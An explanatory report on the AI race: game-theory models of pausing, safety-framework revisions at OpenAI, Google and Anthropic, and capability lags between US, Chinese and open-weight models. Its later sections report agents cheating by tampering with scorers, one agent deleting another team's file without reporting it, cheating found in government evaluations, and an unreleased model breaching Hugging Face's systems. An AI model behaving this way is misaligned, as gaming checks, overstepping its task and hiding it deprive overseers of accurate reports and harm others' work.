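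*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, tries to avoid assuming particular values for the benefits and risks of racing. In its model, two identical countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk of hurrying, they tend to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma therefore arises under only some of the conditions in the 2025 model, and the report does not claim that the United States and China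 must be in one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to locate the boundaries. In its model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Each state has two thresholds, like those in the worked example. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make pausing the best response to a pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the other state does. With twice the uncertainty, the thresholds drop to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning the race.

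These thresholds are far lower than the 7.2 and 22.5 times the prize in the worked example, partly because Roussel and colleagues assume a larger risk from racing. Different reasonable assumptions can therefore put the same two states in different games.

Their model also allows one state to be ahead, which produces a case that a symmetric table cannot show. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is two or three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best to pause even if the follower races, although its chance of winning drops to about 62%. The follower does best to race, since this is its only real hope of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". It fits the arms-race objection better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because the leader wants to stop and the follower would carry on.

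They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and so may be moving towards a stable moratorium. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. This part of the case is weaker than the mathematics because it relies on open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These show concern, but a government worried enough to fund a testing body may still be unwilling to give up a lead.

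### Slowing down when the rival does

All of these models treat the race as a single decision, except RAND's, one version of which plays out over time. But developers can watch each other and change course, and some say they would. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask what would prevent two such companies from pausing.

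In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where even a firm racing alone would rather stop than take more risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

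If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and with high trust an endless race becomes very unlikely. Faster detection does not always help, because each firm would rather stop second. When confirmation comes quickly, waiting for the other to stop becomes more attractive, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

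A second paper by the same economists allows firms to slow down and speed up again, which makes it a model of pacing as well as pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research advances at a fixed speed g, some fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. Whether firms race depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that sums up how dangerous a race would be, and on two cutoffs:

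(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain joint pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. The worked example had the same three cases, but the firms here count only their own lost profits, with no extra cost D. They slow down because the disaster is likely enough, even if they don't care about anyone else.

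Even a very small loss from slowing down alone can be enough to make a firm race. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing expects 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races. A profit-maximising firm would race for that 1.5% difference. If its rival were also willing to slow down, the leader would do better by slowing down than by racing.

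Secrecy makes this harder, because companies build models internally some time before they release them. If a firm can race unseen for a year while safety research and its rival move at half speed, it ends the year half a year ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the range where both equilibria exist, firms can sustain pacing only if the time they can race unseen is short enough. They suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company, as one way to shorten it.

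This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because a team in their 2013 model makes a single irrevocable choice, and it cuts its precautions when it learns that a rival is close. When firms choose repeatedly, they can use the information to reward a rival for slowing down and respond when it speeds up. Publishing how capable everyone's models are could still scare firms into cutting precautions, as in the 2013 model, if they had no way to respond to rivals and no agreement to keep to.

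### What people do in a race

Game-theory models of an AI race assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people online and told each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The company in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, but a winner that had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

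The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played either. The best predictor was what the opponent had just done. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had about 80% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People were apparently responding to each other more than to the danger, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

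The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just played Safe, but this was statistically significant only when Fernández Domingos and Han also accounted for each person's first move. The pattern did not hold for people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent. These results came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. An Unsafe winner could also ruin only themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone.

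*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests frontier language models on the same game and extends it to more than two companies. The models adopted more extreme policies than people do, which is a reason to be wary of results from simulations of an international AI race that use chatbots in place of governments.

### Disagreement, numbers and divided players

The RAND model assumes that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits. They may not, and disagreement can prevent a pause that both sides would otherwise keep. In the worked example with D at 1,000, two equally worried developers could agree to pause. But if B thinks every probability of catastrophe is half what A thinks (1%, 4% and 5%), B's thresholds rise to 1,550 and 4,750, so B sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever A does. A knows this, and its best reply to a racer at that level of D is to race, so both race even though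 A's view of the danger has not changed. Inspectors would not solve the problem, since they would only confirm to A that B was racing. Evidence about the danger might solve it if B found the evidence convincing, and so might a large enough penalty.

Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed and makes the arrival of AGI more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to end up worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market has more or fewer firms than that number. A cap on computing power might therefore reduce the risk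 in one market and increase it in another.

Trust also gets harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. In the worked example with D at 1,000, a developer needed to be 60% sure that its one rival would keep to the pause. Suppose it has four rivals, roughly the position of each of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, and that one defector would spoil the pause. If it judges each rival separately, it must be about 88% sure of each one.

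Finally, companies and countries each contain several players with different interests. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but for simplicity assume that governments direct what their firms do. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration also competes against the other party every four years, and may choose what helps it win the election. Inside a company, a founder, an investor and a safety researcher can face the same catastrophe but stand to gain different shares of the prize. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, for instance, worked for companies that kept training.

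A pause can be easier or harder to achieve depending on whether the competitors share a government. Companies under one government may be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, but that government can require a pause by law and fine any company that breaks it. No authority can do the same to the United States and China, so a pause between them would depend on each preferring to keep it if the other did too.

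## Whether competition has lowered safety standards

Game theory gives reasons to expect companies in a close race to cut their precautions, but it cannot show that any company has done so. The example Osborne gave MPs, Google's stated willingness in early 2023 to "recalibrate" its risk, was only a statement of intent. Better evidence has emerged since then because the leading developers have put safety promises in writing, and anyone can compare these with what they did next.

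Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten theirs, and both mentioned their rivals when they did.

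### Faster tests and a clause about rivals

In November 2023 Matt Clifford predicted that commercial pressure would make it hard for OpenAI to spend six months testing its next model, as it had with GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. In its April 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed evaluations that could keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests, and its experts still carried out slower "deep dives".

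Clifford appears to have been right about the direction of change. It is harder to tell whether safety suffered, because software can run tests in hours that would take people weeks. Shorter testing lowers safety only if the automated tests miss faults that people would have found.

In the same update, OpenAI added that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

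In this clause of its own rules, OpenAI came close to describing a race to the bottom. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to drop their precautions just after an opponent had done so, and the clause lets OpenAI react in the same way. The last condition requires OpenAI to stay somewhat more careful than the least careful developer, but that developer's standards still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. The clause permits OpenAI to do this but doesn't require it, and OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if that happens.

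OpenAI also gave up an older limit, which, according to Fortune (2025), had ruled out releasing any model it rated above "medium" risk. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI gave a reason for the update unrelated to competition, explaining that its models had been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards, but that stronger models were coming and would take more planning to make safe. The "medium" limit had little effect on the company while every model fell below it, and OpenAI replaced it when the limit was about to start blocking products. One would expect this from a firm under commercial pressure, but also from one that had come to trust its safeguards.

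Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework again in August 2026, this time in response to an accident and a test result. One unreleased model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, had possibly reached a critical level of hacking ability. The company changed its safety practices in response to both.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the parliamentarians' letter

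Google's case involves a promise it had made to governments. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google advertised that the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card at the time, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Three weeks later, Google published a simplified six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

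At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. It had made a similar promise under a G7 code of conduct. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. If so, Google tested the model but skipped the report. That is less dangerous than releasing an untested model, but without the report nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had been tested.

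On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter about the episode. TIME counted 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties among the signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

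The campaigners' detailed case is narrower than the letter. PauseAI notes that on 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card, but did not name them there or in its technical reports up to June. PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of one Seoul commitment by publishing its first safety report almost a month late. It accuses Google of explicitly breaking only one other, by not saying whether governments had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked.

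Browne wrote that if companies like Google treat their commitments as optional, "we risk a dangerous race" to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards. He warned that broken commitments could lead to a race, whereas Osborne had argued that the race was already causing companies to drop safeguards. The timing also fits Osborne's account, since Google released the model to the public, as a "preview", before its safety document was ready. The case shows that Google was willing to launch without the document, but competition may not have been the reason. The document may not have been finished in time, or managers may have thought that a preview did not need one.

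### What became of Anthropic's undertaking to pause

Anthropic's change matters most for a pause because the company had once promised to stop training under certain conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy but kept what it called "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

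Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide list on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A developer that takes the dangers seriously has thus adopted the arms-race objection as company policy. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment in response to what it expected rivals to do.

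Press reports consistently give competition as a motive for the change. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* relays a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

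Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less related to rivals. Its researchers had found it much harder than they expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Some of the safeguards it had once planned might also be impossible for a company to build alone. A RAND report on protecting models from theft judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

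Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, depending on what competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor has merely introduced a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

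None of these promises covers a race in which one close rival has weak safeguards. This gap is serious because, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a close rival tempts the leader to cut corners. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, the company writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, so it can still decide not to.

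People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, someone at the company points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still see a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. Both sides can be right, because a company can follow a policy's terms and still disappoint people who relied on it. For anyone trying to arrange a conditional pause, whether Anthropic followed its terms matters less than the fact that a rival cannot safely stop in return for a promise the other side can rewrite once it becomes a disadvantage.

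### Standards that rose

Amodei has long argued that competition can also raise standards, through what he calls a race to the top. One company shows that a safety practice is workable, and its rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or reputation. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example of a race to the top is recruitment. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few candidates had done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in the practice. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but believes that the race to the top is a powerful counterweight.

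The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for his view. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Anthropic's commitments also made it build safeguards it might otherwise have put off. To meet its ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have since added similar ones.

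However, the Bletchley summit took place in the same months that the first frameworks appeared, so government pressure may partly explain them. Companies can also copy each other's exceptions as easily as their safeguards. Ten months after OpenAI reserved the right to respond to a careless rival, Anthropic made its own promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The resemblance does not prove copying, but one would hope for stricter promises from a race to the top.

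California, New York and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has published a separate governance document to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. A company cannot change these laws itself, as it can its own policy, but they leave developers a good deal of freedom over how strict their frameworks are, so competition can still affect the content.

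The revision that ended Anthropic's promise to pause also increased what the company has to disclose. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside reviewers assess it. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to ask for such a review. Anthropic (2026) had already published a report that February on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold requiring one. Judging whether the company's standards fell in 2026 therefore means weighing its weaker promise about pausing against its stronger commitments on reporting.

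Governments also test the models now. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Developers would probably not have publicised this finding themselves, which is a good argument for having someone else do the testing.

Two episodes in 2026 suggest that a frightening result inside a company can slow it down even when its rules do not require it to. In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its undertaking, the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reported that the company had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models to do. OpenAI had also halted some of its training that summer. Neither company stopped training altogether.

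Much of the case for a race to the top comes from Anthropic, the company that benefits most if people believe it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and thinks he is sincere. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf expects the company's safety proposals to be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". Anthropic's handling of its pledge to pause supports that criticism, although the company continued to pay for safeguards that cost it less than pausing would have.

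### The same pressure, very different results

Cases like these compare a company with its own earlier promises. Researchers can also look for the effect of competition by comparing rivals at one time, using results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, such as by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

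Gray Swan has tested 20 models in this way. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
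| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These developers compete for many of the same customers, yet the highest cheating rate among their agents is almost 80 times the lowest. Competition therefore does not force every company down to the same level. A leading developer can still sell an agent that rarely cheats, so companies do not have to be careless to keep up.

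The table is a poor guide to each company's overall standards, though. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers most of the spread across the industry, and two of Anthropic's differ by ten percentage points. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. With only 25 scenarios, small gaps between models mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for such uncertainty to explain.

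Customers also notice and dislike cheating, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. A customer gains nothing directly from a model's refusal to help with chemical weapons, and a race to the bottom is more likely on safeguards that mainly benefit everyone else. In Gray Swan's test of chemical weapons safeguards, a single attempt to get round them succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. The rivals again differed, but both models' safeguards stopped most single attempts.

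A single set of results cannot show whether all the developers would have done better with less competition. To find out, Gray Swan would need to repeat the same tests over several years in which competitive pressure changed. Its tracker may slightly change that pressure, since buyers can now compare models on safety using figures the developers did not produce. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so its independence is worth monitoring.

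### Competition, second thoughts or error

Competition lowered a safety standard if the company would have kept the standard with slower or fewer rivals. No one can observe what companies would have done in 2025 with less competition, so the evidence has to come from the reasons they give and from the timing and details of each change.

The companies' stated reasons point to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both included provisions about rivals in their safety rules, and Anthropic named competition as one reason it rewrote its rules. But a company may prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a safeguard cost too much. Anthropic also wants laws that would apply to its competitors, and its argument for them is stronger if a company cannot be careful on its own. The explanation may still be true, but given these motives, the company's word is not enough to establish it.

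Other changes look more like second thoughts about the risk. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger. Both arguments are reasonable. But the second change took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, and a company in a hurry would have wanted it whether or not the argument was right.

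Some failures seem to be the kind of mistake any organisation makes with a new procedure, although people also make more mistakes when they are rushed. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

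The three explanations can work together, as Anthropic's difficulty in assessing biological risk shows. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone do dangerous work, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer without close rivals could wait for the result before training the next model. In a race, the company has to decide on the newer model while it is still unsure, because its evidence is always about an older one. Competition can weaken a safety standard this way even if nobody at the company chooses to lower it.

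Most of the visible cases also come from companies that promised a lot. Anthropic's promise to pause made headlines when the company dropped it because few others had offered anything as definite. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, appears in none of the disputes over broken promises described here. Counting broken promises therefore makes the more ambitious companies look worse than those that promised little, and may discourage others from making definite promises.

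Competition has clearly weakened what some leading developers are willing to promise about safety. The evidence that it has made their models less safe is much weaker, since the same companies added safeguards and published more about their models' risks over the same period. The weaker promises count against the part of the arms-race objection that relies on today's leaders staying careful as long as they stay ahead. Anthropic promises extra delay only when it has a significant lead or when its competitors are careful too, so a narrow lead over a careless rival would not commit it to delay.

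## How much ground a pausing developer would lose

Anthropic's promise of extra delay and Scott Bessent's objection to an American pause both depend on how far ahead the leader is and how fast its competitors are progressing. Researchers can now roughly estimate both quantities.

### What six months is worth

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line through the scores of models that set a record on release. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

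Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), 5 points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, that lead equals about 4.3 months of progress. A developer that paused for six months while its rivals kept to the trend would give up 7 points, more than the entire lead.

In practice the margin lasted eight days at most. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The trend measures how fast the best score rises on average, but it can't predict what a rival is about to release. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had paused, it would have fallen behind as soon as the other released its next model, and a six-month pause would have left it about 7 points behind.

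A developer that paused for six months in 2023 would have lost less ground, about 3 points, because the trend before reasoning models was only 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it in Epoch's data, Claude 3 Opus, came out more than eleven months later and scored 126.5. The margins of error are several points wide, but the Future of Life Institute's claim that six months was too short for others to catch up looks right for that year.

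Fable 5.2 may also be a sign that the ground a developer would lose in a pause of a given length is still increasing. The trend predicted a score of about 168 for the week of its release, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record, and the model scored at the very top of that range. But Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", and Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average. Higher scores also don't translate neatly into usefulness. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

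### How far behind China and open-weight models are

If the US government paused all American companies at once, the gap between those companies would matter less than the gap with China. Every record-holder since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

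Measuring a lag in months is hard because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely get the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 says an analyst can compare the trailing model with the nearest frontier model below its score, with the nearest one above, or with a fitted trend line, which scaling01 prefers.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. Its lag is 5.3 months measured from the nearest record-holder below it, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and 4.4 months measured from the nearest one above it, GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The trend line passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. Uncertainty about the score affects the estimate more than the choice of comparison does. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from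 154.7 to 159.7, and on the trend line those scores correspond to lags of about seven months and three months.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, performs about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it had the models attempt 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks, including one on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

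| Measured by | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
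| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the followers have come closer on hacking. It warned that this does not predict whether they can match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 apparently did not match them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking, although it was only about five months behind on Epoch's general index.

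The choice of test can also make a gap nearly disappear. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Strong models now get most of the older public questions right, and some may have seen the answers in training, so a model can be half a year behind another and still score within a few per cent of it. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, used standard coding benchmarks to place it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, models only three weeks to two months older. The same problem may explain the 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity.

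All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but companies also work with models they have not released. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model helped prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. The true gap between two developers could therefore be wider or narrower than the public scores suggest.

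### What lengthens or shortens a lead

Access to chips is the clearest American advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such access. People quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

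Export controls may become somewhat less effective over time, because chips are smuggled and developers who are short of them have more incentive to use them efficiently. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a model's connections). The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, a country with fewer chips can still narrow the gap.

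Ideas spread across borders faster than chips do. OpenAI released its first two reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scores higher than either on Epoch's index. Published research speeds up this spread. So do researchers who change employers, because they know which experiments failed, and companies seldom publish those. A pause could make this worse for the pausing company if its most ambitious researchers left for a rival that was still training.

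Followers can also learn from a leader's outputs through distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" model on answers collected from a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve Alibaba's Qwen model. Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student still needs computing power, but it saves the follower a lot of expensive trial and error.

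Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the US government was pressing China to restrict the practice and Chinese companies would rather take credit for their own research.

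### Followers who learn from the leader

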